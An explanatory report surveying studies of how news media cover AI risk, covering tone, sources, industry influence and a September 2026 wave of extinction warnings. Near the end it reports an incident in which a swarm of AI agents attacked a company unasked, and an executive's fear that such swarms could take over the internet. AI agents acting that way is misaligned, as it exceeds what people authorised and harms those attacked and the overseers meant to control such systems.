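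Coverage also varied somewhat with outlets' politics, which Allaham and colleagues measured using ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that places news outlets on a scale from left to right. Outlets at either end covered nearly every kind of risk more than the least biased outlets did. Those on the right covered existential risk the most, at 9.1 percent against 6.8 percent on the left, and environmental risk the least. If these shares, like the global ones, cover only articles that already report a harm, they show that partisan outlets mention more kinds of harm in each of those articles, but not that they write about AI's dangers more often.

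The study's most dramatic figure comes from right-wing outlets in Australia and New Zealand, where 23.1 percent of articles raised existential risk and 61.5 percent raised societal risks. Those percentages match 3 and 8 articles out of 13. Allaham and colleagues say such outlets made up only a small part of the sample, so the finding may rest on a few articles.

*Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a second study by the same three researchers, compared six countries more closely. It drew on the same news database and dates as the first, so the two studies are not independent evidence. It sorted the harms into seven categories from the MIT AI Risk Repository, which combines 56 earlier lists of AI risks. GPT-4o did better with these broader categories. The table shows four of them as shares of each country's articles that reported a harm.

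| Country | Articles | Economic, social and environmental harm | Malicious use | Discrimination and toxic content | System safety and failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 7,983 | 37.4% | 31.1% | 20.2% | 20.1% |
| Britain | 2,114 | 36.8% | 38.0% | 21.2% | 18.9% |
| India | 1,255 | 28.9% | 34.6% | 15.5% | 14.8% |
| Australia | 561 | 34.6% | 38.7% | 20.5% | 14.4% |
| Israel | 266 | 25.2% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 21.4% |
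| South Africa | 206 | 44.7% | 32.5% | 24.3% | 18.4% |

None of these columns measures coverage of human extinction. The last column comes closest, but it covers both AI that pursues its own goals against human wishes and software that is merely unreliable or hard to explain. It therefore doesn't show that a fifth of American risk coverage is about losing control of AI. The share about extinction could also be higher than the column's figure, because an article about terrorists using AI to build a biological weapon would be counted under malicious use.

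American and South African outlets wrote most about economic, social and environmental harm, while outlets in the other four countries wrote most about malicious use. Allaham and colleagues suggest that the South African focus may reflect the importance of social justice there. It may equally reflect the interests of one newsroom, the Daily Maverick, which supplied 72 percent of the South African articles. The Jerusalem Post similarly supplied 71 percent of the Israeli articles.

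Left-wing and right-wing outlets in the United States often made opposite complaints about the same category of risk. Discrimination and toxic content appeared in 36.1 percent of risk articles from right-wing outlets and 24.9 percent from left-wing ones. Stories in left-wing outlets included mortgage software that discriminated against applicants of colour, and a woman who was wrongly arrested while eight months pregnant because of a facial recognition error. Those in right-wing outlets included chatbots biased against conservatives and a Google system that drew America's founding fathers as people of colour. In articles about malicious use, right-wing outlets warned that the government would "make AI woke", while left-wing outlets warned that AI would spread far-right propaganda and false claims of voter fraud.

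On system safety, the examples from right-wing outlets were about humanity losing control of its civilisation or dying out, while those from left-wing outlets were about ChatGPT's lack of a moral compass and its easily broken safeguards. This fits the higher share of existential risk in right-wing outlets worldwide, though the two findings draw on many of the same articles. It is a little surprising, because people on the right often describe fear of AI as a left-wing cause.

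These contrasts call for some caution because GPT-4o summarised each harm instead of quoting the article, so some of the loaded phrases that Allaham and colleagues quote may be the model's rather than the outlets'. Two websites, Hot Air and NewsBusters, also supplied more than half of the right-wing articles. NewsBusters exists to document what it sees as liberal bias in the media, so it was likely to report that chatbots have a liberal bias.

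### Counts from 2025 and 2026

More recent research suggests that extinction remained a secondary theme until the middle of 2026, but gives no share to compare with the 7.2 percent. The content analysis in *Disappointment or hype* (2026) found that three leading American dailies emphasised everyday uses and current effects over speculative futures. In *Perceptions of AI*, Sanchis (2026) analysed 6,006 articles published by 500 outlets in 45 markets between January and June 2026. She works for CARMA, which measures media coverage for corporate clients, and wrote the report partly to advise public relations staff.

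Sanchis tracked 16 narratives about AI, including "AI as an existential threat", which did not reach the top four. Those were AI as a productivity miracle, the need for guardrails, AI as a trusted partner and the international arms race. Her results for 2025 give more support to Weiss-Blatt and colleagues. The leading risk in that year's coverage was AI operating beyond meaningful human oversight, which is at least related to the fear of losing control, but would also include a bank letting software reject loans without a human check. In 2026, cybercrime, misinformation and other more immediate threats overtook lack of oversight as the leading risk.

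All of these counts ended before the biggest burst of attention. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), an online panic broke out in early September 2026, when millions of people discovered that leading AI researchers routinely debate the odds of human extinction. A resignation post by Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, had helped set it off. The articles Sanchis and Simon counted run only to June. No count that includes the September surge appears to have been published, so it is unknown what share of that month's AI coverage concerned extinction, or whether that share has since fallen.

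## Is AI coverage more hopeful or more fearful?

Most counts find more favourable than unfavourable coverage of AI, though the margin varies a great deal between newspapers and the tone has probably become a little more cautious over the years. Critics disagree about which way the coverage leans. Weiss-Blatt and colleagues see a panic, while the Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* calls the coverage "industry-led and generally positive, even uncritical". The small share of stories about extinction doesn't settle whether the press is too negative, because journalists can write gloomily about AI without mentioning extinction.

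### Coverage before ChatGPT

The older studies cover a period when the press wrote far less about AI than it does today, and about much weaker products. In *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019) coded 399 articles that five newspapers published between 2009 and 2018. They report at least one benefit in 53 percent of the articles and at least one risk in 48 percent. But they also sorted the articles into those with benefits only, risks only, both or neither, and by that count 49 percent mentioned a benefit and 47 percent a risk. The narrow lead for benefits is therefore doubtful, and the two appeared about equally often.

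However, the articles were generally more concrete about risks than benefits. Chuan and colleagues rated how specifically each article described the benefits and risks it mentioned. Misuse, ethical problems, job losses, privacy and technical shortcomings all scored higher than any benefit. Journalists of the time were vague about threats to human existence, and also about how AI would improve people's lives.

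For *Where exactly between utopia and dystopia?*, Cools, Van Gorp and Opgenhaffen (2022) read 1,039 articles on AI and automation published in the New York Times and the Washington Post between 1985 and 2020. They identified ten frames, ranging from "Gate to heaven", in which technology is a cure-all, to "Frankenstein monster", in which people have lost control of it. Coverage became more hopeful after the late 1990s.

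Fast and Horvitz found almost the reverse in the New York Times between 1986 and 2016. According to *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), they saw largely optimistic coverage in the earlier decades and more criticism in recent years. The results may differ because Cools and colleagues included automation, which often involves job losses. The long-run trend is less certain than either study alone suggests.

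Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media’s Narratives on AI*, reviewed earlier research on AI coverage. Most studies had found positive coverage overall, and some had found a slight negative trend. Nguyen and Hekman found such a trend in 3,098 articles published by four American and British outlets over 11 years. Ryazanov and colleagues also point out that the New York Times was the main source of articles in six of the most comprehensive studies. Much of what researchers know about media coverage of AI before 2022 is therefore based on one newspaper.

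### Hype and disappointment

*Disappointment or hype*, by Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, defines hype more strictly than the common sense of any exaggeration. The language must raise very high hopes, for example through talk of revolutions and breakthroughs, and the amount of coverage must be growing. Disappointment rhetoric describes how AI falls short of earlier expectations. *Technological Hype and AI in Journalism* argues that hype can have effects even when its predictions prove wrong, because it directs attention and resources.

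Hopeful and fearful coverage are not the same as good and bad news. A journalist can praise a modest product without hyping it. Some researchers also speak of "doomsday hype", which combines very high expectations of AI's abilities with an emphasis on catastrophe. Optimistic transhumanists and people who fear extinction both expect AI to become extremely powerful, so an article about how poorly AI works contradicts both.

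Vicsek and her colleagues studied 208 articles in which AI was a central topic, published in three American dailies between July 2021 and June 2022. Coders judged whether each article mainly stressed AI's advantages (benefit framing) or its harms and failings (cost framing). Eighteen percent of the articles mentioned only advantages, and 15 percent mentioned only harms and failings.

| Newspaper | Articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs | Neither dominant |
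|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Post | 48 | 29% | 50% | 21% |
| New York Times | 60 | 38% | 43% | 18% |
| Wall Street Journal | 100 | 58% | 27% | 15% |
| All three | 208 | 46% | 37% | 17% |

Benefits led overall only because of the Wall Street Journal, a business newspaper that supplied nearly half of the articles. In the other two newspapers combined, costs led by 46 percent to 34. If each newspaper counted equally, benefits would lead by only 42 percent to 40.

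Few articles contained hype, and it was often limited to a sentence or two connected with someone in the industry who had a stake in the product. Disappointment was more common and sometimes ran through a whole article, such as a New York Times piece on how IBM's Watson had fallen short of the company's grand visions. The Wall Street Journal published favourable coverage of AI but also several articles criticising AI hype. Some articles presented AI's slow progress as good news because it would preserve jobs.

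The most common complaint, made in 53 percent of the articles, was about AI's technical limits. Only five articles mentioned mass job losses, and only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. Vicsek and her colleagues conclude that AI was in a mild phase of disappointment. It was less clear whether their second condition for hype was met, because there was less coverage than in 2019 but much more than in the early 2010s.

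Tone varied most with who was quoted. Vicsek and her colleagues looked for invested sources, meaning people with a stake in the AI product under discussion, including university researchers describing their own systems.

| Sources in the article | Articles | Mainly benefits | Mainly costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only invested sources | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| Invested and other sources | 115 | 46% | 32% |
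| No invested sources | 41 | 12% | 71% |

An article's subject may determine both its sources and its tone, so these figures don't show that the sources caused the tone. A reporter covering a product launch naturally calls the company, while one investigating a discriminatory algorithm calls its critics. The last row includes articles that quoted nobody, some of which were presumably opinion pieces. Articles that quoted only invested sources could still be critical. In the New York Times, 38 percent of them stressed costs, because the journalists added their own criticisms, compared with only 7 percent in the Wall Street Journal.

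The whole sample predates ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022. Many of AI's failings that journalists described in 2021 have since disappeared, and its abilities and the public debate about it have changed greatly. The study is good evidence that these newspapers weren't hyping AI just before the boom, but it can't show how they have covered AI since.

### Coverage since ChatGPT

Ryazanov and colleagues compared AI coverage in the six months before ChatGPT's release with the six months after, using 5,846 articles from 18 popular free news sites. Attention to AI rose tenfold, and the articles linked AI more closely with danger. The software labelled the kind of situation each sentence described, such as a warning with a speaker and a topic, but didn't score tone. More warnings could therefore mean that journalists had become more fearful or that they were reporting other people's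 fears. The second explanation accounts for at least part of the change, because experts and political leaders also became more prominent. The study period ended on 31 May 2023, after two open letters that spring about AI's dangers, so it may have captured an unusually anxious moment.

But coverage from that spring was not uniformly alarmed. Roe and Perkins, in *'What they're not telling you about ChatGPT'*, found a complex and "at times paradoxical" portrayal in 671 British headlines from January to May 2023. *The next media-fueled moral technology panic?* (Dubèl, Wolfers and colleagues, 2025) tested for a panic more directly. It used a language model to class every sentence mentioning ChatGPT in 2,056 Dutch articles from January to October 2023 as positive, neutral or negative. In a developing panic, coverage should grow more negative over time and attribute ever larger effects to the technology.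 The study found no clear sign of a panic. This counts against the technopanic claim in the Netherlands, but American coverage may have been different, and attitudes to one chatbot may not match attitudes to the more powerful systems people fear.

Magalhães and Smit doubt that "hype" is the right word for AI coverage. They studied the New York Times, the Dutch newspaper De Volkskrant and Brazil's Folha de S.Paulo between June 2020 and September 2023. *Less hype, more drama*, the University of Manchester's summary of their research, describes a recurring theme of "open-ended technological inevitability", in which AI is certain to transform society but nobody knows how. All three newspapers often compared AI with nuclear weapons and climate change.

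Magalhães argues that journalists served the interests of big technology companies by presenting AI as inevitable, and that they should have given more space to people who call for radical resistance. The first claim is plausible, and presenting AI as inevitable would undermine AI safety advocates just as much, since a halt seems pointless if nothing can stop AI. The second claim is a political judgement that an analysis of newspaper articles can't establish.

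Over a longer period, the change in tone looks small. For a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)*, Paluch (2026) analysed 14,752 articles from American newspapers and magazines. He used software to count positive and negative words and, separately, words that express hopes or threats about the future. The general tone became more negative by about 0.03 standard deviations a year, or 0.2 over the seven years. If the scores follow a bell curve, an average article at the end of the period was more negative than about 59 percent of articles at the start, compared with 50 percent if the tone had not changed.

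Language about the future became more positive by nearly the same amount, mostly in politically centrist outlets. Vicsek and her colleagues found a similar pattern in 2021 and 2022. Of the articles that discussed only the present, 48 percent leaned towards AI's drawbacks and 39 percent towards its benefits, while most of those that compared AI's present with its future described the future as better.

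Paluch found no clear overall change in tone in the month after ChatGPT's release. This doesn't contradict Ryazanov and colleagues, who studied six months of coverage and looked at talk of danger rather than overall tone. But Paluch searched only for the phrase "artificial intelligence", so he missed articles that referred only to "ChatGPT" or "generative AI".

### Compared with other news

Much of the news is about wars, crimes and scandals, so negative articles about AI may just reflect how journalists write about everything. In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) tested this by comparing 8,924 articles about AI with 4,000 about other subjects. The articles came from 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East, and ran from January 2022 to September 2024. Two language models rated each article's tone and summed up its moral, the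 lesson a reader might take from it.

An estimated 33 percent of North American articles about AI were negative, compared with 13 to 15 percent in the other regions. But 41 percent of North American articles about other subjects were negative, and coverage of AI was less negative than coverage of other subjects in every region. In North America, articles linking AI to politics, the media or law tended to be negative, while those about healthcare, finance and computer chips were more positive.

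North American articles were also 15 percentage points more likely than those from other regions to carry a cautionary moral, such as a lesson about risk or greed. The gap shrank to 5 points when Piper and Pearman adjusted for tone, which they take as a sign that the caution is mostly part of a wider habit of negativity in North American news. The adjustment is a little circular, because a cautionary lesson helps make an article negative. The comparison with other subjects is stronger evidence, but those articles aren't a random sample of the news. Piper and Pearman drew them from search results for "AI" that turned out to be about something else. The low figures abroad also don't prove that coverage there is fairer, since the Chinese state controls much of China's press.

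### The most recent counts

Counts that reach into 2025 find more positive coverage than negative. *The Artificial Intelligence Narrative* covers 20,581 headlines from August 2024 to July 2025, of which 18.3 percent were positive, 5.1 percent negative and about three-quarters neutral. The study calls this an optimistic bias, which goes too far, because accurate headlines would also lean positive if AI companies had more successes than failures that year. Headlines are also a poor guide to the articles below them.

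The Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) reports a manual count of 498 articles about AI in Danish companies. It classed 47 percent as positive and 32 percent as neutral, leaving about a fifth that were neither. Business news may be more favorable to AI than other news because companies announce new products more readily than failed ones. But the "productivity miracle" was also a leading narrative in Sanchis's broader 2026 sample.

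None of these studies repeats the coding that Vicsek and her colleagues used, so it is unclear whether the same three newspapers have become more hopeful or more fearful. The closest is *Artificial Intelligence in 2024* (2025), a Virginia Tech thesis on 300 articles from those newspapers. Its eight frames include misuse and misinformation, environmental impact, and "AI Boom vs. Bubble", so the debate about inflated expectations was still going on.

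### What counts as good news

A positive article about AI usually says that a product works or will make money. In the sample from 2021 and 2022, 57 percent of articles described AI as fast, capable or working well. Economic benefits appeared in 29 percent, improvements to human life and well-being in 25 percent, and medical benefits in 16 percent. Chuan and colleagues' main categories of benefit were similar: economic gains, human life and well-being, and less bias or inequality.

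Neither list has a category for longer lives or a changed human condition. "Human life and well-being" could include both a treatment for ageing and an app that helps people sleep. Health coverage was mostly about nearer-term technology. Cools and colleagues found that it often concerned precise surgical robots and software that detects disease, which almost everyone welcomes, including transhumanists.

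The category closest to transhumanist hopes is Cools and colleagues' "Gate to heaven", which presents technology as something that will improve us as human beings. But their standard example is a future where nobody has to work, and the frame appeared most often in articles about work and science. In *Reframing Datafication*, Paganoni and Becerra (2026) sorted English and Spanish coverage of AI and big data into six narratives, including AI versus humans, technology as business, and surveillance. One of the six covers the fear that AI will outdo or wipe out humanity, but none covers the hope that it will help people live longer.

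These categories alone can't prove that transhumanist hopes were absent, but the articles' vocabulary and time frame provide more direct evidence. Ninety percent of the 208 articles focused on the present, and only five were exclusively about the future. "Superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" hardly appeared, and articles that used these terms tended to criticise them as unrealistic. Benefits outnumbered costs in this sample, yet the ideas that matter most to optimistic transhumanists were almost missing. Both terms have become much more common since, but counting positive articles still wouldn't show how journalists treat them.

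Classifying a story as benefit or cost framing does not show whether it takes transhumanist hopes seriously. In one invented example, a bank reports that a chatbot has cut its costs by a tenth. In another, economists warn that an AI-designed drug could add thirty years to people's lives and bankrupt the pension system. A coder would class the first as benefit framing and the second, most likely, as cost framing, but only the second takes seriously the transhumanist hope of much longer lives.

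## Who gets quoted in stories about AI?

Journalists interpret AI in their own words more often than they quote other people's interpretations. In the eight newspapers that Zai and colleagues studied, the article's writer supplied 62.6 percent of the frames, businesspeople 13.4 percent, scientists 11.5 percent and politicians 3.2 percent.

The journalists' share is so large partly because newspaper reporters present claims in their own voice. If a reporter states, without crediting anyone, that AI will speed up the search for new drugs, a coder records a favourable progress frame with the reporter as its speaker, even if the idea came from a company's press release. The study counted speakers but did not trace where they got their ideas, so outside groups probably influence more of the coverage than their shares suggest.

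Leaving out the journalists themselves gives a better picture of whom they quote. Business supplied 36 percent of the remaining frames and scientists 31 percent. Zai and colleagues had predicted that business would dominate, and they count the prediction as a failure because scientists came so close. The last column of the table shows the results of their software search for speakers in the same newspapers.

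| Speaker | Human coders | Human coders, journalists left out | Software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journalists | 62.6% | – | 14.6% |
| Business | 13.4% | 36% | 18.6% |
| Scientists | 11.5% | 31% | 20.8% |
| Experts outside science | 6.3% | 17% | Almost none |
| Politicians | 3.2% | 9% | 32.8% |
| Military, courts, citizens and interest groups | 3.0% | 8% | About 12% |

Most groups talked about their own line of work. Businesspeople and politicians tended to appear alongside economic arguments, and politicians also appeared alongside calls for regulation. Scientists were linked both to sweeping claims about AI (the "boon and bane" frame) and to discussion of its uncertainties and limits. A biologist might call the use of AI to study protein structures a great step forward and then add that it isn't reliable yet.

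Most groups spoke in AI's favour more often than against it. Politicians and businesspeople were the most euphoric, and scientists leaned the same way. The main exception was civil society, which for Zai and colleagues means citizens, interest groups such as digital-rights organisations, and experts outside science. Their sweeping claims about AI were more often apocalyptic than euphoric. They were also the most critical of AI's economic effects, although slightly more of their positions on those effects were favourable than unfavourable. Speakers from the military and the courts leaned critical too, but there were very few of them.

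### Human coders against software

The software ranked politicians as the leading speakers, with ten times the share that human coders gave them. It searched for names of people and organisations that were the grammatical subject of a sentence. Two of the researchers sorted the names into groups, and the software counted how often each group appeared. It did not check whether a person was speaking or whether the sentence related to AI. It also missed most of what reporters contributed, because they almost never name themselves in their own articles.

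An invented story of three sentences shows how this goes wrong:

> Anna Weber, the health minister, toured the clinic on Monday. Weber lost her father to cancer in 2019. The clinic's new AI system finds deadly tumours that doctors miss.

A human coder would find one frame in this passage, a favourable progress frame with the journalist as speaker. The software would count a politician twice and no journalist. The passage praises AI, but a program that rates tone by vocabulary could also classify it as negative because it contains words such as "lost", "cancer" and "deadly".

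Zai and colleagues found a similar disagreement over tone. In both the progress and economic frames, human coders found mostly favourable positions, while the software found mostly unfavourable ones. They attribute this to the software's inability to take context into account. They seem to contradict themselves on the boon and bane frame, saying first that human coders found more favourable positions in every frame, and then that the software found substantially more in this one. The inconsistency matters here because this frame covers both extinction and paradise.

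They also report that the two methods' lists of speakers did not differ significantly, which must be a mistake. Their test result (a chi-square of 56.2 with seven degrees of freedom) would occur by chance less than once in a billion times, not 22 percent of the time as they state.

The two methods did agree that progress was the most common frame and ethics the rarest. Such large automated studies are therefore more trustworthy on what the news covers than on who is speaking or which side they take. A program that misreads praise of cancer software as criticism will make the same mistake whether it reads a thousand articles or a million, so a larger sample makes its results look more precise without correcting the error.

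Comparisons over time are safer, provided the error stays about the same. The slow drift in tone that Paluch measured by counting words could be real even if his scores for every year were too negative. But if newspapers wrote more about AI in war, the scores would fall even if the papers' opinion of AI hadn't changed. Ryazanov and colleagues add that many sentiment studies rely on "black-box methods", which makes it hard to tell why an article got its score.

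Language models should avoid the crudest of these errors. Piper and Pearman prompted theirs for the "emotional tone or evaluative stance of AI in the story", in one word. A model that interprets this prompt correctly should classify the clinic story as favourable to AI. But tone and stance are different, and an article about a dying patient whom AI helped could be sad in tone and admiring in stance. One word per article also can't show whether an executive, a critic or the reporter held that view. Human coders make mistakes too, but eleven people are less likely to share the same mistake than one program is to repeat it.

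### How large is industry's share?

Industry's share of sources matters partly because stories with invested sources tend to be more favourable in tone, as *Disappointment or hype* found. The best-known claim that industry leads the debate comes from Brennen and Nielsen's *An Industry-Led Debate*. It covers eight months of reporting by six British outlets in 2018. A third of the sources came from industry, about twice as many as from universities and six times as many as from government. Twelve percent of the articles mentioned Elon Musk. Nearly 60 percent were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives, according to the Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*.

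Barakat (2024), in *Interrogating Mainstream Reporting on Artificial Intelligence*, gives a much higher figure for the New York Times, where 67 percent of the people quoted in a sample of AI articles from January to March 2024 worked in commercial technology. Barakat, a researcher at The Maybe, a firm concerned with the politics of technology, noticed that the newspaper called company insiders "AI experts" but a Berkeley professor an "outside expert". She doesn't report how many articles she sampled. Some covered company news, such as a lawsuit brought by Musk's social network X, and such stories are likely to quote people from the industry.

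The three studies count different things, as the table shows.

| Coverage | What the percentages count | Business | Science or universities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six British outlets, 2018 | Sources | 33% | 17% |
| Eight newspapers in four countries, 2020–2022 | Frames from anyone but the journalist | 36% | 31% |
| New York Times, early 2024 | People quoted | 67% | Not given |

Industry's share was therefore about the same in the first two studies, despite the apparent gap between 33 percent and 13.4 percent. Scientists were quoted much more in the later study, but it is hard to say whether journalists had changed their habits, because the studies also covered different newspapers and countries.

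German newspapers quoted scientists and businesspeople about equally after ChatGPT's release. *Who dominates the discourse on ChatGPT?*, by Lüders, Promies and colleagues, examined ten German publications from November 2022 to April 2024. It found that practical knowledge, such as how to build a chatbot, dominated the coverage. The study distinguishes this from epistemic expertise, the ability to explain how a chatbot works and where it fails. Independent assessments of how the technology works were scarce, even though the newspapers quoted scientists about as often as businesspeople.

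Many prominent academics also work for companies. In *Industry, Experts, or Industry Experts?*, Brennen, Schulz and colleagues (2019) listed the 150 most cited AI academics in each of Britain and the United States, then searched news archives from 1980 to September 2019 for their names. Those with a paid job at a company made up 16 percent of the list and received 18 percent of the academic citations, but 65 percent of the news mentions. Per person, they were mentioned roughly eight times as often as other academics in Britain and eleven times as often in the United States. A statistical model that adjusted for factors such as career length gave larger but very uncertain ratios, 35 in Britain and 21 in the United States. More than half of the academics in each country had no mentions.

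These ratios may exaggerate the advantage of a company job. The researchers counted anyone with an academic email address as an academic, including Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI lab, DeepMind. A few famous executives could account for much of the gap. Fame may also lead to a company job rather than result from it, because companies like to hire academics who are already well known.

### How reporters find their sources

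Brennen and colleagues also interviewed 17 British technology journalists, who gave mostly practical reasons for calling the same people. A new source takes time to find and may not say anything usable. One journalist said that when somebody speaks well, "you kind of stick to them for maybe too long". Several who worked for tabloids or online outlets had to meet traffic targets, which encouraged them to return to topics that had attracted readers before. Some reused quotes from press releases or other outlets' articles, which a tabloid reporter described as "bridging the line with stealing". Because of this reuse, someone who appears in one story is likely to appear in several more.

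These habits help explain why ten people in each country received at least 70 percent of all mentions. An academic's citation count made no detectable difference. Reporters on a deadline need someone who knows the subject, answers the phone and can explain it in two sentences. The best researcher may not answer the phone or be able to explain it that briefly.

Companies make themselves easy for journalists to find. One journalist estimated receiving at least one email about AI every day. Some journalists strongly denied writing stories from press releases, while others said they did so regularly. University press offices have become more professional, but many can't match the effort companies put into publicity.

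Companies can also set the timetable through embargoes, in which reporters receive information early and agree not to publish it before a certain time. Suppose Northmere, the invented drug-design company, plans to announce a second drug on a Thursday at 9 a.m. On Monday its press office sends the research to a dozen reporters under embargo and offers one of them an exclusive interview with the founder. The reporters have three days to read the research, more than they would get without an embargo, but Northmere has chosen the date, the documents and the reporters. On Wednesday afternoon one reporter needs an independent comment and calls a professor who has always been helpful. All twelve stories appear on Thursday at nine, and by noon other websites have rewritten them using the same two quotes.

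Nobody in this example has behaved badly, but an exclusive interview puts some pressure on a reporter, who may worry that a harsh article will rule out the next one. For *Balancing Product Reviews, Traffic Targets, and Industry Criticism*, Brennen, Howard and Nielsen (2020) interviewed British technology journalists and editors. They conclude that technology journalism "remains interlaced with the technology industry", which they argue could undercut critical and independent reporting.

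Reporters who want more than the official account have to earn sources' trust, which takes time. In PEN America's *Is Fear Around AI Overblown?*, a Wall Street Journal reporter describes sources who ask whether their conversations are being secretly recorded, and compares credibility to "tiny pebbles" that gradually add up. Few newsrooms can pay for much of this reporting. An expert in Straight Arrow News' *AI is evolving faster than the news can tell you what's happening* says economic pressure makes deeper reporting difficult, so audiences get "more of what's new and less of what's nuanced". The British interviews took place before ChatGPT, when far fewer reporters covered AI, so today's AI reporters may work differently.

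### Who speaks about extinction?

Stories about human extinction may depend on as small a group of people as stories about product launches do, but the evidence is thin. For her master's thesis at the London School of Economics, *Sci-Fi-Pilled Male Myth-Making*, Horváthová (2025) collected 196 British newspaper articles that mentioned AI as an existential risk in the six months after ChatGPT's release. Most mentioned it only in passing. She then read five closely, from the Daily Mail, the Independent, the Guardian, the Times and Scotland's Herald.

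The five articles usually quoted an influential person on the danger and then moved on to another subject, such as jobs, regulation or competition with China. Musk, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton came up often. All the sources were men from rich countries. This partly reflects the field, since only 18 of the 300 highly cited academics that Brennen and colleagues set out to study were women, and those women received about 7 percent of the news mentions.

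Horváthová chose the five articles for their variety, so they can't show how often the other 191 quoted the same men. Her thesis is more useful as a description of how such articles can work than as evidence of who dominates them. She says openly that she is left-wing and opposes the focus on distant catastrophes, which helps readers judge her interpretation. She wrongly describes Altman as a prominent effective altruist and Bostrom as the founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk. These errors weaken her claim that all five articles featured people or institutions involved in effective altruism without naming the movement.

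Two of the five articles were not written by reporters. A novelist wrote the Guardian article, which dismissed the apocalypse as a distraction, and two Oxford professors wrote the Times article. Opinion pages let people make a whole argument in their own words, but an editor still has to accept it, and being well known or a professor presumably helps.

### Where would a transhumanist come in?

A transhumanist who has spent twenty years thinking about AI and ageing, but has no company, laboratory or campaign, is unlikely to be quoted in a story about Northmere's new drug. She has nothing to launch and no press officer to email reporters. A reporter who needs an independent comment will look for a lung specialist or a computer scientist. The reporter already has Northmere's founder as an optimist and wouldn't call her for criticism. Readers then hear the hopeful case from someone who will profit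 if they believe it, and who is more likely to talk about this drug than about whether people should live to 150.

She could also get into the news by writing an opinion article or a book. A book would come with a publisher's publicity staff and give reporters a reason to call her the week it came out. A university post would help more. Two of the 12 academics with the most news mentions in Brennen and colleagues' study were philosophers, so reporters don't turn only to people who build AI.

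None of these studies can show how often transhumanists are quoted, because all of them classify speakers by occupation, not belief. Kurzweil, who has worked for Google, would probably count as industry, and Bostrom in his Oxford years as an academic. The woman in the example would count as a citizen or an expert outside science. In the Zai study, she would fall into the civil society group, whose members were the most critical of AI. A few optimists in that group would barely change its average.

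Independent transhumanists aren't the only people who struggle to get quoted. A nurse whose hospital has bought an AI system, or someone who fears extinction but belongs to no organisation, would face most of the same difficulties, and human coders found very few ordinary citizens among the speakers in news stories. Reporters' working habits could therefore be enough to keep independent transhumanists out of the news. Tracking coverage of people who lost an institution but kept their views could test whether dislike also plays a part. Oxford closed Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute in April 2024. If reporters mainly wanted an Oxford philosopher, his share of mentions in AI coverage should have fallen afterwards, though the book he published that spring would complicate the comparison.

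## How do journalists cover warnings from AI companies?

AI companies also make news when their own staff warn that AI is dangerous. These people are worth listening to because they have seen systems that outsiders haven't, but they also tend to profit from those systems, which is a reason for suspicion. Journalists rarely have long to weigh this inside knowledge against the financial interest. For example, over nine hours on a Saturday in September 2026, the leaders of the four biggest AI labs came out in favour of slower development, and NBC's breakfast programme opened with the story on Monday morning.

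### A week in September

On Tuesday 8 September Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he was resigning from Anthropic because he feared AI could destroy humanity. The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown* quotes Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, accusing both companies of "gambling with our lives". Another young Anthropic researcher put the chance of AI killing everyone above 10 percent. Brothers (2026) noted in *Fear of an AI Apocalypse Escalates with Dire Warnings from Tech World*, the introduction to an episode of Fox News's media podcast, that politicians and pundits were echoing the warnings by Friday.

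The next morning, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, but that companies must increase their models' capabilities more slowly. One reason was that AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, which he said had drastically sped up progress since about the summer. The other was an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face although nobody had asked them to. The attack did little damage, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet.

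*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) lists the responses in order. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops AI, posted "Dario is right" an hour after the essay appeared. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed at 12:30 p.m. At 7 p.m. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind called the direction correct but wanted to work through the details. Late that night the venture capitalist David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", meaning an attempt to shape regulation in the industry's favor.

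In his first response, on Sunday, President Trump accepted that AI needed some regulation but blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces", according to PBS News' *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026). On Monday he wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and alleged a "SICK conspiracy" against AI and data centres. *Trump Says AI Doesn't Need More Guardrails* (Schwartz, 2026) reports that he also compared the safety concerns to the "hoaxes" behind his first-term impeachments and said regulation could bankrupt the industry.

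NBC's Savannah Guthrie opened that morning's "Today" with "Doomsday warning!" and told viewers that the country's leading AI developers wanted a slowdown and thought humanity was at risk. David Muir opened ABC's "World News Tonight" with Trump "rejecting the new and dire warnings about AI", and mentioned a former researcher's estimate of a more than 10 percent chance that AI could kill all humans within a decade. Both quotes come from Fox News' *BROADCAST BIAS* (2026), which dates Muir's words to 15 September. He more likely spoke on the 14th, the day of Trump's posts, because Bonilla had written about his introduction in *ABC, NBC Evening News Lead with AI Doomerism, CBS Brings Nuance* (2026) by 1:11 a.m. on the 15th.

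Guthrie was right about the slowdown but vaguer than Amodei about the danger. Amodei's 6-to-12-month forecast was about control of the internet, and he listed cyberattacks, bioterrorism and economic disruption as risks, along with losing control of AI. Neither opening, as Fox News quotes it, mentioned that Amodei also expects AI to cure most major diseases.

### Earlier warnings

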